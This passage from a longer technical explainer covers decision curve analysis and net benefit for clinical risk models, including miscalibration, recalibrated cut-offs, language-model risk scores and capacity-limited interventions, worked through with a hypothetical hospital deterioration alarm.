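The shape of a decision chart thus depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Kerr and colleagues show this with a hypothetical blood marker. They keep the marker's distribution among people with the outcome the same in every population, and do likewise for people without it. Where 35% of people have the outcome, the model based on the marker has a much higher net benefit than treat none but does not always improve on treat all. Where 1% have it, treat all has a negative net benefit at every threshold above 1%. Predicted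 risks also depend on prevalence, so a person with a marker value of 1 has a risk of 15.5% where the prevalence is 10% and 1.6% where it is 1%.

### The first decision curves

Vickers and Elkin's original example was a decision surgeons make before they remove a cancerous prostate. The cancer may have spread to the seminal vesicles, two glands behind the bladder, but a pathologist can confirm this only after the operation. Talluri and Shete (2016) explain in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve* that surgeons can leave the tips of the vesicles in place to protect the patient's long-term bladder control, but the cancer may come back if it has already spread there. Surgeons can estimate the risk of spread with models that use predictors such as PSA and the Gleason score, a grade for how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope.

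A surgeon who worries more about recurrence than incontinence will remove the seminal vesicles at a lower predicted risk that they contain cancer. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin compared several models over a range of these risk thresholds. The curves showed at which thresholds a model was worth using, how much benefit it brought, and which model was best. Drawing them required no data on how bad patients find incontinence or how often the cancer returns.

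The 2008 paper gives a more detailed example, using data from 740 men who had a biopsy because of a raised PSA, 192 of whom (26%) had prostate cancer. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying everyone at thresholds above about 10%, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. Vickers and colleagues thought that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, and doubted that many would demand a risk as high as 50% before having a biopsy. The model was the best policy at all likely thresholds, so they concluded that using it would improve outcomes.

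The improvement varied widely within that range. A model based on PSA measurements, age and a physical examination had a net benefit of 0.159 at a threshold of 15%, 0.117 at 25% and 0.094 at 35%. Calculated from the prevalence, the net benefit of biopsying everyone is 0.129, 0.013 and −0.139 at the same thresholds. Compared with biopsying everyone, the model was therefore worth three extra cancers found per 100 men at 15% and about ten at 25%.

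These figures could still be too optimistic, because the researchers tested the model on the same men they used to build it, and a model can fit chance patterns in its own data. The paper gives the example of a model built from 20 columns of random numbers in a sample of 500 patients, 10% of whom have the outcome. The model will typically have an AUC of about 0.70 in that sample, although it has no predictive value and its AUC in new patients would be 0.5. A decision curve drawn from the original sample could make such a model look useful.

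To measure the effect on net benefit, the researchers drew smaller samples from the 740 men and built a new model in each. At a threshold of 25%, the average net benefit was 0.122 in samples with 100 cancers and 0.130 in samples with 20, compared with 0.117 in the full data. Their preferred correction divides the patients into ten groups and predicts the risks in each group with a model built on the other nine. Repeating this 200 times with different groups lowered the average to 0.117 for samples with 100 cancers and 0.110 for samples with 20.

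Small samples also make net benefit imprecise. With 20 cancers, the middle 90% of the uncorrected results at a 15% threshold ran from 0.116 to 0.222, and the lower end is worse than biopsying everyone. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In classical decision theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected utility even if the difference is not statistically significant. Vickers and colleagues give the example of someone hurrying home whose records show that one bus route averages 30 minutes and another 35. The faster route is the sensible choice, whatever the p-value. But the 2008 paper accepts that doctors may want more certainty before they replace an established practice with a model, and that confidence intervals can help decide whether more research is worthwhile. A hospital that installs an alarm has to train staff and may find the alarm hard to remove,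 so the decision is harder to reverse than a choice of bus route.

### Other ways to express the result

A net benefit of 0.061 is hard for most people to judge. Kerr and colleagues prefer standardized net benefit, which is net benefit divided by the prevalence and has a maximum of 100%. In one of their examples, with a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 6%, the model has a net benefit of 0.055, or 55% of the maximum. A policy that treats 55% of the people with the outcome and nobody else would have the same net benefit. Treating everyone would achieve 43% of the maximum. In the hospital example, the model's standardized net benefit is 76%, 61% and 45% at the three thresholds.

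When the threshold equals the prevalence, standardized net benefit equals the Youden index. For the hospital's model, both are 61% at a threshold of 10%. Reporting the Youden index is therefore the same as reporting standardized net benefit at that threshold, which may not be the one anyone would use to make decisions.

Standardizing net benefit hides how many people benefit, though it doesn't change which model is better in a given population. A standardized net benefit of 60% is equivalent to six true positives per 100 people if the prevalence is 10%, and six per 1,000 if it is 1%. A hospital deciding whether an alarm justifies its cost needs the unstandardized figure.

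Where current practice is to treat everyone, a model is useful mainly because it spares people the intervention. The net number of interventions avoided per patient is the model's net benefit minus that of treat all, divided by the harm weight. At a threshold of 10% in the hospital example, this is (0.061 − 0) × 9 = 0.55, or 55 visits avoided per 100 patients. The model actually avoids 73 needless visits per 100 patients and misses two patients who deteriorate. Each missed patient is as bad as nine needless visits, so the net figure is 73 − 18 = 55. This is equivalent to avoiding 55 needless visits without missing anyone, but readers can easily mistake it for a literal count.

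*Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) uses this measure to evaluate adding a cholesterol test to a model that predicts coronary artery disease from age and sex. The model helps doctors decide which patients with chest pain should undergo cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart. At a threshold of 15%, doctors would have to measure cholesterol in more than 300 patients to avoid one catheterization. At a threshold of 30%, the difference in net benefit is 0.0171, and doctors would have to test about 25 patients. Even 300 blood tests are probably worth doing to avoid one catheterization, since they are cheap and nearly painless, but 300 MRI scans would not be.

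The test tradeoff is the number of people who must have a test for each additional true positive, if false positives stay the same. It equals one divided by the gain in net benefit. *Reporting and Interpreting Decision Curve Analysis* calculates it for 3,616 men, 313 of whom had high-grade prostate cancer. The basic model used PSA and a physical examination, and the extended model added two measurements from an ultrasound scan through the rectum. The scan raised net benefit by 0.0114, equivalent to finding 1.1 more cancers per 100 men. One divided by 0.0114 is 88, so the scan is worthwhile if doctors and patients would accept 88 scans to find one additional high-grade cancer.

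An analyst can also include the burden of a test in the calculation. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect. The test harm is one divided by that number, and the analyst subtracts it from the model's net benefit. Suppose nurses in the hospital example had to enter each patient's data by hand, and the hospital would accept this for at most 40 patients per deterioration found. The test harm would be 1/40, or 0.025. At a threshold of 5%, the model's net benefit would fall from 0.076 to 0.051, slightly below that of treat all, so visiting everyone would be better. If software collected the data automatically, the test harm would be close to zero and using the model would remain the best policy.

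None of these figures shows the workload, so Kerr and colleagues propose a second chart, which plots the number of people flagged at each threshold and how many of them have the outcome. In their simulated data on prostate cancer, at a threshold of 20%, 746 of every 1,000 men would have a biopsy, and 328 cancers would be found. The net benefit is 0.22, which is equivalent to finding 220 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies, but a clinic would need to plan for 746 biopsies.

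### Reading the curve at one threshold

A decision curve is meant for comparing policies at the same threshold. The reader finds a threshold on the horizontal axis and sees which line is highest there. If one model is highest across all reasonable thresholds, people who disagree about the threshold can still agree on the model. If two curves cross within that range, the choice between them depends on the threshold.

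When everyone agrees on a threshold, only the net benefit values at that threshold are needed, not the rest of the curve. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a consensus that doctors should prescribe statins to people whose five-year risk of a cardiovascular event is above 20%.

It is a mistake to choose a threshold by comparing net benefit along the curve, because the weight given to needless visits changes with the threshold. The hospital's model has a net benefit of 0.076 at a threshold of 5% and 0.045 at 20%. At 5%, a needless visit subtracts one nineteenth as much as a timely visit adds, and at 20% it subtracts a quarter as much. The score is higher at 5% partly because the calculation assumes that needless visits do less harm. That assumption doesn't change the harm they actually do, so the higher score is not a reason to choose 5%.

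Choosing the threshold where a calibrated model's decision curve is highest would always give a threshold of zero, because the curve never rises as the threshold increases. At zero, false positives count as harmless and the best policy is to treat everyone, whether the intervention is a minute of a nurse's time or major surgery. Kerr and colleagues explain that an analyst can draw the curve from the predicted risks and the outcomes alone. Those data contain no information about how much the intervention helps or harms anyone, so the threshold has to come from another source.

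They also warn against choosing the threshold where the model's lead over the alternatives is largest. In the hospital example, the model's net benefit exceeds the better of treat all and treat none by 0.023 at a threshold of 5%, 0.061 at 10% and 0.045 at 20%. For any calibrated model, the lead is largest at the prevalence, which is 10% here. As the threshold rises towards the prevalence, the net benefit of treat all falls at least as fast as the model's, so the lead cannot shrink. Above the prevalence, treat none stays at zero while the model's net benefit falls or stays level, so the lead cannot grow. The largest lead shows where a model helps most compared with having none, which has no bearing on how bad a false positive is.

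The four utilities in the prostate biopsy example imply a threshold of 10%. If doctors instead set the cut-off at 25%, an older risk calculator called PCPT has a lower expected utility than biopsying every man, but on the decision curve at 25% it has a higher net benefit. *A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* attributes the reversal to a cut-off that is inconsistent with the utilities. Both results are correct, but the expected utility result applies to people with a threshold of 10% who use the wrong cut-off, and the net benefit result applies to people whose threshold is 25%.

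Each threshold represents a different view of harm and benefit, so a chart should include only thresholds that someone might reasonably choose. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* counts plotting too wide a range of thresholds as an error. For biopsies to find high-grade prostate cancer, Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% because they consider it unreasonable for any patient or doctor to require a higher risk before a biopsy. Their model is better than biopsying everyone except at thresholds below 2% or 3%. They think such low thresholds would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer. The same curve could therefore support using a model for one procedure and biopsying everyone for another.

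## When scores are not accurate probabilities

A decision curve uses the threshold twice, first as the cut-off that determines whom the model flags and then as the source of the harm weight for false positives. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, call these "two distinct roles" and separate them. If c is the cut-off and t is the threshold, net benefit becomes

NB(c, t) = TP(c)/n − (FP(c)/n) × t/(1 − t)

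where TP(c) and FP(c) are the numbers of true and false positives at cut-off c. The decision curve sets c equal to t, which is right only if people who score t have a risk of t.

Suppose the model in the hospital example doubles every risk, so that a patient with a true risk of 10% scores 20% (and anyone with a true risk above 50% scores 100%). A hospital with a threshold of 20% then unknowingly visits everyone whose true risk is at least 10%. For every 1,000 patients, it makes 250 visits instead of 120, of which 80 are timely and 170 needless. A needless visit still does a quarter as much harm as a timely one does good, so net benefit is 0.080 − 0.170/4 = 0.0375, compared with 0.045 if the scores were accurate. The difference is equivalent to missing 7.5 more deteriorations per 1,000 patients.

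### How a model becomes worse than no model

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, rearranges the formula to show when this kind of error does real damage. If s is the share of people the model flags and r is the event rate among them, which is the positive predictive value, then

NB = s/(1 − t) × (r − t)

The doubled model flags 25% of patients, and 32% of those deteriorate, so its net benefit is (0.25/0.80) × (0.32 − 0.20) = 0.0375, as before. A model is better than treat none only if the event rate among the people it flags is above the threshold. By the same algebra, it is better than treat all only if the event rate among the people it does not flag is below the threshold.

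Larger errors can break either condition. Suppose a model quadruples every risk and a hospital's threshold is 40%. The team visits the same 250 patients, but only 32% of them deteriorate, which is below the threshold. Net benefit is −0.033, so the hospital would do better to switch the system off. Now suppose a model reports a fifth of each patient's true risk and the threshold is 2%. The team leaves 750 patients alone, and 20 of them (2.7%) deteriorate, which is above the threshold. Net benefit is 0.077, compared with 0.082 for visiting everyone.

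In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) studied these failures by simulating 500,000 patients for each combination of AUC and event rate. They calculated the correct risks and then distorted them in four ways. Every distortion reduced net benefit, and some made the model worse than one of the two default policies.

| Error in the scores | Thresholds below the event rate | Thresholds above the event rate |
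|---|---|---|
| Too high for everyone | Lower net benefit | Sometimes worse than treat none |
| Too low for everyone | Sometimes worse than treat all | Lower net benefit |
| Too extreme | Sometimes worse than treat all | Sometimes worse than treat none |
| Too close to the average | Lower net benefit, never worse than treat all | Lower net benefit, never worse than treat none |

Scores that are too close to the average are harmless in this sense because the true risk is even further from the average than the score. If the event rate is 20%, a patient who scores 5% has a true risk below 5%, so leaving that patient alone is right for anyone with a 5% threshold. Scores that are too extreme are more dangerous. In the simulations, their average equalled the event rate, so comparing the two averages would have missed the problem.

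Miscalibration reduced net benefit less for models with a high AUC and for thresholds near the event rate. A calibrated model outperforms the default policies by the most when the threshold equals the event rate, so miscalibration has to be larger there to make the model worse than those policies. A hospital with a threshold far from the event rate has the most reason to check calibration, but it may also have the fewest patients with scores near the threshold to check it on.

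### Miscalibrated models in practice

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison, on two million patients, of two models available to British doctors for predicting the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold for preventive treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Van Calster and Vickers note that NICE Framingham was worse than treating no one at thresholds of about 20% and above, despite its slightly higher AUC.

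More recently, *Segmental Glomerulosclerosis Subclassification in the Oxford Classification System (MEST-C)* tested an international tool that predicts the five-year progression of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. The tool predicted an average risk of 48.1% for its highest-risk group, well above the observed rate, and its net benefit fell below zero at thresholds between 40% and 50%. A modified model that used more detail from the biopsy predicted 33.4% for the highest-risk group, close to the observed rate, and its net benefit was positive throughout.

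Scores can be inaccurate because a model fits chance patterns in a small dataset, laboratories measure a marker differently, or the patients change. A model from a hospital where the outcome is common often overestimates risk where the outcome is rare, but prevalence alone does not predict the direction of the error. *Calibration* describes a model for coronary artery disease built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. The model still overestimated risk in Innsbruck, even though 44% of patients there had the disease.

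Calibration doesn't have to be perfect to prevent harm. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels. The weakest requires only the average risk to be right, and the strictest requires the right risk for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider utopian. At the third level, 10% of the people who score 10% have the outcome, and so on for every score. They prove that this is enough to keep net benefit from falling below the default policies of treating everyone or treating no one. Hoessly adds that the guarantee holds only on average, so a calibrated model's curve can dip below a default policy by chance in a finite sample, and that good overall calibration can hide harm within groups. A model can also avoid harm without reaching the third level. One that gives 80% to people whose risk is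 90%, and 20% to people whose risk is 10%, is miscalibrated but never worse than the default policies.

### Moving the cut-off

A hospital that knows how its scores are wrong can correct the decision without changing the model. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, define calibrated net benefit for this purpose. The calibration curve gives the observed event rate at each score. The analyst finds the score at which that rate equals the threshold, uses it as the cut-off, and leaves the harm weight unchanged:

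calibrated NB(t) = NB(C⁻¹(t), t)

where C is the calibration curve and C⁻¹(t) is the score at which the event rate is t. For the model that doubles every risk, a score of 40% corresponds to a true risk of 20%. Moving the cut-off to 40% restores the original 120 visits and the net benefit of 0.045. The method works only if the curve rises throughout, since otherwise several scores could correspond to the same threshold.

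Pfohl and colleagues estimate the calibration curve with a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the score. If the regression has intercept a and slope b, the log odds of the corrected cut-off for a threshold t are (logit(t) − a)/b, where logit(t) is the log odds of t. They applied this to models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using the insurance records of 5.8 million Americans and the guideline thresholds for statins, 7.5% and 20%. Their standard model overestimated risk somewhat, so the best cut-off for a 7.5% threshold was above 7.5%. Some alternative training methods seemed to have a higher net benefit than the standard one, but the advantage disappeared once each model used its corrected cut-off. The alternatives were better calibrated near the threshold but did not predict the outcome any better.

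The same comparison can show where a loss comes from. When Pfohl and colleagues trained models with a strong penalty for unequal error rates between groups, net benefit fell sharply, and moving the cut-off recovered most of the loss. The figures slightly overstate the recovery, because the researchers estimated the calibration curve and measured net benefit on the same test data. This probably matters little with two fitted numbers and so many patients, but it could matter more at a single hospital, which has far fewer. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* recommends at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for a flexible calibration curve. That means about 2,000 patients if 10% deteriorate, and about 20,000 if 1% do.

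### What recalibration alone could gain

Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, propose a curve that needs no estimate of the calibration curve. They call it the upper envelope decision curve. To construct it, the analyst

1. picks a threshold t and fixes the harm weight at t/(1 − t);
2. calculates net benefit with that harm weight at every possible cut-off, including those that flag everyone and no one;
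3. plots the highest of these values at t;
4. repeats this for other thresholds, for example in steps of one percentage point.

For the model that doubles every risk, the five policies in the hospital example have net benefits of −0.125, 0.015, 0.038, 0.045 and 0 at a threshold of 20%. The envelope is the highest of these, 0.045. The model's own decision curve is at 0.0375, which is 0.0075 lower. Millard and colleagues call this difference the calibration gap. Taking the highest value is valid because all five have the same harm weight, unlike the points along an ordinary decision curve.

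Reading scores as probabilities can lose most of a model's net benefit, even when the model separates the groups well. Millard and colleagues simulated 10,000 people, 20% of whom had the outcome. Scores averaged 0.6 for people with the outcome and 0.4 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both groups. A score of 0.5 is equally likely in either group, so it corresponds to the average risk of 20% and is the right cut-off for a 20% threshold. Someone who reads the scores as probabilities will instead set the cut-off at 0.2 and flag nearly everyone. These distributions give a net benefit of about 0.01 at a cut-off of 0.2 and about 0.12 at 0.5.

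The envelope shows the most that recalibration could achieve without reordering patients. If it is barely above treat all and treat none, the hospital needs a better model. In a small dataset the envelope will be too optimistic because the analyst picks each cut-off after seeing who had the outcome. Millard and colleagues suggest confidence intervals for both curves.

After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that turn out to be benign. Van Calster and Vickers built a model to predict benign tissue using 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. Its scores were too extreme there, and it was worse than a default policy at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. Recalibration fixed this, but they recalibrated and retested the model on the same patients.

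### Choosing a cut-off without local data

A hospital that has just installed a model may expect some miscalibration without knowing its direction. For this situation, Rothblum and Yona choose the cut-off with the smallest worst-case shortfall in net benefit. For each cut-off, they consider every possible model whose error stays within a limit and measure how far net benefit could fall short of what the best cut-off would have achieved. They prove that if the scores are perfectly calibrated, setting the cut-off at the threshold leaves no shortfall.

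If every score may be wrong by up to α, the cut-off should still equal the threshold t when t is between α and 1 − α. When t is between α/2 and α, the cut-off should be 2t − α, and when t is below α/2, the hospital should visit everyone. The rule for high thresholds is the mirror image. With errors of up to ten percentage points, a hospital with a threshold of 20% keeps its cut-off at 20%, one with a threshold of 8% uses a cut-off of 6%, and one with a threshold of 4% visits everyone. At low thresholds, a missed case is many times worse than a needless visit, so the hospital lowers its cut-off in case the scores are too low.

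A version of the rule that limits the average error was tested on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. It improved decisions when the model was developed on a small sample. With larger samples, assuming a large error made the cut-offs too cautious and reduced net benefit. The rule also removed the harm among patients with low oxygen levels, for whom the model was badly calibrated because it did not include oxygen as a predictor. The rule is therefore a reasonable safeguard while a hospital collects outcomes, although the hospital has to guess α. Once the hospital can estimate the calibration curve, it can correct the actual error instead.

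### Alerts that give no score

Many AI systems show only an alert or no alert. As with any test that has two results, changing the threshold changes only the harm weight, so the decision chart contains a single line that falls as the threshold rises. Millard and colleagues show that each point on a receiver operating characteristic curve corresponds to one such line.

Suppose the vendor in the hospital example hides the scores and sends an alert when a patient's true risk reaches 10%. The alert has the same net benefit as the 10% cut-off at every threshold, for example 0.038 at a threshold of 20%. Of the patients it flags, 32% deteriorate, compared with 2.7% of the others. By Hoessly's conditions, the alert is therefore better than both default policies for any hospital with a threshold between 2.7% and 32%. The calculation is valid even though the alert gives no probability, because the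 threshold serves only as a harm weight. However, only the vendor can change the cut-off, and a hospital with a threshold of 20% would gain another 0.0075 in net benefit from a higher one.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce the same kind of output when asked to label a patient as high or low risk. A hospital might hope to convey its threshold in words. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They had four models released in 2024 classify 768 women by diabetes risk, with prompts that gave 11 different cost ratios of missed cases to false alarms, in three wordings.

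A model that used the information correctly would lean further towards "high" as missed cases became more harmful and further towards "low" as false alarms did. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording did both and kept the answers in the right order across the ratios. More often, a larger number pushed the answer the same way whichever error it described. The models' internal activations separated women with and without diabetes about as well as conventional classifiers do, with an AUC of about 0.83, so the models failed at turning risk into a decision. Newer models may do better, but a hospital can't assume that a threshold written in a prompt has any effect without running this kind of test.

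Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four, had a sensitivity of 88% and a false positive rate of 51% without any cost information. With those rates, its label would be better than both default policies at thresholds between about 12% and 48% in a clinic where 35% of patients develop diabetes.

### Language models' confidence as a risk score

Users can ask a language model to write a probability, or they can use software to read the probability that the model assigns to the answer "yes" before it produces any text. *TRIAGE* (2026) cites tests of six open models on five medical datasets, in which the written probabilities separated patients less well than those read by software. Written probabilities also tend to cluster on a few values, which limits the repairs described above because a cut-off can only fall between values the model uses.

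The extracted probabilities can be far from the true risks. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a system that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. Its raw probabilities averaged about 21%, but about 6% of people developed the disease. A clinic with a 20% threshold would have set its cut-off below the average score, so the developers calibrate the probabilities before use. *CURA* (2026) finds that the vast majority of studies of clinical language models concentrate on discrimination and pay little attention to calibration.

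*Cite What You Explore* (2026) uses net benefit to score three language models that predict eight diseases, where a positive result sends the patient for a follow-up review. On both datasets, the models' raw probabilities had a worse Brier score (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) than predicting the prevalence for every patient. The researchers then fitted a correction on one part of the data and applied it to another. At every threshold tested, all three corrected models had a higher net benefit than reviewing every patient.

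This is good evidence that recalibration can make such scores usable, and it is stronger because the recalibration was tested on separate patients. It is weaker evidence that the models are worth using. The thresholds lie below, near and above the average prevalence, and at those above it, reviewing no one is already better than reviewing everyone. Averaging over eight diseases at one threshold also assumes that missing any of them is equally bad compared with a needless review.

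Confidence in an answer differs from risk. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) evaluates confidence by checking whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and uses decision curves only for predicted risks that lead to a specified action. Confidence is easy to convert to risk when the question is whether one patient will deteriorate, since 90% confidence in "no" is a 10% risk. But 90% confidence in one of several diagnoses does not give the probability of the particular outcome that would justify a visit.

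A language model can misrepresent even an accurate probability when putting it into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models describe likelihoods consistently but with poor calibration, and that giving them probabilities from a statistical method does not fix the calibration on its own. If a nurse acts whenever the text contains "high risk", that phrase is the cut-off, and the hospital has to count how many of the patients described that way later deteriorate.

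## When there are too few interventions to go round

In every calculation so far, the hospital can visit every patient it flags. Net benefit adds up the results of separate decisions, as if visiting one patient never prevented a visit to another. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) distinguish independent decisions from decisions that share a fixed quota, such as who gets an intensive care bed. They recommend net benefit for independent decisions with a known threshold. Statin prescriptions are nearly independent, because a pharmacy can usually fill one more. But a response team has only a few nurses and a fixed shift, so visiting one patient can leave no time for another.

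Suppose the hospital in the example has a threshold of 10% and flags 250 of every 1,000 patients, but the team has time for only 60 visits. The decision curve shows a net benefit of 0.061 however the team chooses whom to visit. If it visits the 60 patients with the highest risks, 38 visits are timely and 22 are needless, so net benefit is 0.038 − 0.022/9 = 0.036. If it answers alerts in the order they arrive, its 60 patients are roughly a random sample of the 250, of whom 32% will deteriorate. On average it then makes 19.2 timely visits and 40.8 needless ones, and net benefit is 0.015.

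A team that cannot see the scores can still do better if the hospital raises the cut-off. At 20%, the model flags 120 patients, half of whom will deteriorate. Visiting 60 of them at random gives a net benefit of 0.027. At 45%, the model flags only the 60 highest-risk patients, and net benefit returns to 0.036.

### Realized net benefit

*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses the term "realized net benefit" for the net benefit a hospital can achieve under a capacity limit, and gives formulae for it. In the paper's case studies, a hypothetical model recommends patients for intensive care. If only three beds are available, the fourth patient cannot have one, however high the risk, and realized net benefit falls. The paper calls this an absolute constraint. Under a relative constraint, the hospital can convert surgical beds into intensive care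 beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost net benefit, but with a higher penalty for false positives.

The same idea works for response teams. Suppose that after its 60 visits the hospital can borrow surgical nurses for another 60. Because surgical patients have to wait, a needless visit by a borrowed nurse does a quarter as much harm as a timely visit does good, instead of a ninth, so the threshold for borrowed visits is 20%. The next 60 patients on the list have risks between 20% and 45%, and 22 of them will deteriorate. Visiting them adds 0.022 − 0.038/4 = 0.0125, which raises realized net benefit from 0.036 to 0.048 and recovers about half of the net benefit lost to the shortage. Borrowing more nurses would not help, since the remaining patients have risks below 20%.

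An analyst can calculate all this before the alarm goes live. Singh and colleagues suggest that hospitals use the result to avoid projects whose benefit a capacity limit would greatly reduce, or to find a way round the limit, as with the converted beds.

### The price of a place

A visit to a patient with risk r produces a true positive with probability r and a false positive with probability 1 − r. Its expected value, measured in true positives, is

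r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t) = (r − t)/(1 − t)

With 60 places, the last patient the team visits has a risk of 45%. At a threshold of 10%, that visit is worth (0.45 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.39 true positives. Giving a place to someone else would deprive this patient of a visit, so each place has an opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative given up) of 0.39 true positives.

Deducting 0.39 for every visit to account for the shortage lowers the value of a timely visit to 1 − 0.39 = 0.61 and raises the harm of a needless one to 0.11 + 0.39 = 0.50. The ratio of harm to value is 0.82, which is the odds of a 45% risk, the risk of the last patient served. These odds become the effective harm weight for choosing patients, and the cut-off rises from 10% to 45%.

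The harm weight in the net benefit formula should stay at 1/9 because the counts of 38 and 22 already reflect the limit on interventions. Also raising the weight to 0.82 would count the shortage twice.

A cut-off of 45% reflects how scarce visits are. It doesn't mean that a needless visit does nearly as much harm as a timely one does good. For a patient with a 30% risk, a visit would still do more good than harm, with an expected value of 0.22 true positives. The hospital doesn't visit this patient only because others need the visit more. A capacity limit therefore makes it unsafe to infer a threshold from a hospital's behaviour, since a high cut-off may reflect either strong concern about false alarms or a shortage of nurses.

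The cut-off changes whenever capacity does, even if nobody's view of harm and benefit has changed.

| Visits available per 1,000 patients | Visits made | Risk of last patient visited | Timely visits | Realized net benefit | Price of a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 45% | 38 | 0.036 | 0.39 |
| 120 | 120 | 20% | 60 | 0.053 | 0.11 |
| 250 | 250 | 10% | 80 | 0.061 | 0 |
| 400 | 250 | 10% | 80 | 0.061 | 0 |

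If the hospital has 400 visits available, it should leave 150 unused, because the remaining patients have risks below 10% and a visit would do them more harm than good on average. If it has fewer than 250, it should use them all. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) likewise proposes raising the cut-off above the threshold to maximize total net benefit within the limit. However, giving more places to one group then leaves fewer for another, and maximizing the total can conflict with the interests of the worst-off group.

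The table also helps a hospital decide whether to spend money on staff or on a better model. Doubling the number of visits from 60 to 120 adds 0.018 to net benefit. With 60 visits, a perfect model would make every visit timely and raise net benefit by 0.024, to 0.060. Doubling the team would therefore achieve about three quarters of the gain from perfect prediction, which is unattainable in practice. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) formalizes this comparison for public services that screen people for help, and finds that prediction is not always the most important part of the system.

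Beds are harder to value than visits because patients occupy them for different lengths of time. *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed‐days* calculates the opportunity cost of a patient's stay as the net benefit per day that the second-best patient would have gained from the bed, multiplied by the number of days the first patient stays. Suppose one patient has a 50% risk and needs a bed for ten days, while two others each have a 35% risk and need five days. At a threshold of 10%, the bed is worth 0.44 true positives if the first patient gets it and 0.56 if the other two do, so a hospital that fills beds strictly in order of risk would make the worse choice.

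Wages also don't give the right price for a nurse's time. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* points out that standard cost-effectiveness analysis assumes a given sum displaces the same amount of health whatever it is spent on. If nurses are scarce and the hospital can't hire more, using an hour of their time displaces more health than spending the same hour's wages on something the hospital can easily buy.

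### Comparing models when the number of places is fixed

A fixed number of places simplifies the choice between models. If every model fills the same K places among n patients, the share of patients served is K/n, and Hoessly's form of net benefit becomes

NB = (K/n) × (PPV − t)/(1 − t)

where PPV is the positive predictive value among the patients served, also called precision. K, n and t are the same for every model, so the model with the highest precision has the highest net benefit. Flores and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that sensitivity at K places gives the same ranking too.

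Suppose a rival model's top 60 patients include 35 who deteriorate, compared with 38 for the hospital's model. The hospital model's net benefit is higher by 0.0033 at a threshold of 10% and by 0.0038 at 20%. It leads at every threshold, though by different amounts. Doctors who disagree about how bad a needless visit is can therefore agree on the model, provided they agree that all 60 visits are worth making.

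Calibration matters less here as well. A model that doubles every risk puts the same 60 patients at the top of the list as the accurate model, so its realized net benefit is the same. But the hospital still needs accurate probabilities to judge whether the last place is worth filling. With 400 places, ranking models by precision would compare them on 400 visits each, when the hospital should make only 250.

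A hospital with a fixed number of visits can therefore compare vendors by asking each how many deteriorations occurred among the 60 patients it ranks highest. The AUC is a poor substitute because it also depends on the order of patients who would never get a visit, although that order can matter if the hospital doesn't yet know how many visits it will have.

### When staff do not start with the highest risks

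Two recent measures build the capacity limit into a single number. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) multiplies a model's sensitivity by the share of its flags that staff can act on. For the hospital's 10% cut-off and 60 visits, that is 80% × 60/250, or 19%. Zhang, Tran and Weng (2025), in *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework*, divide the number of true positives reached by the number that staff would reach if they chose people at random from the whole population. Their formula is

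[s × PPV + (k − s) × (P − s × PPV)/(1 − s)]/(k × P)

where k is the share of people whom staff can serve, P is the prevalence, and s is the share flagged or k, whichever is smaller. If the model flags fewer people than staff can serve, the formula gives the spare places to unflagged people at random. For the 10% cut-off and 60 visits, the result is 3.2: the team makes 19.2 timely visits, and random visits would produce six.

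If the team visited the highest-risk patients first, it would make 38 timely visits, and the true ratio would be 6.3. The formula gives 3.2 either way because it uses the precision of all 250 flags. Scaling sensitivity down has the same limitation. Both measures therefore suit an alarm that shows no score, but they undervalue a model that is especially good at picking out the patients at greatest risk. Neither subtracts anything for the harm of a needless visit.

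Many services can't serve the people at highest risk first because people have to request a place. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a service that hands out places at random among those who ask, whether or not they got an alert. In its example, 100 people have true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the service can take 20. Each person has a 10% chance of asking without an alert and a 60% chance with one.

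| People alerted | Requests | People served | True positives served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 15 | 15 | 9.8 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 20 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 20 | 14.2 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 20 | 14.0 |

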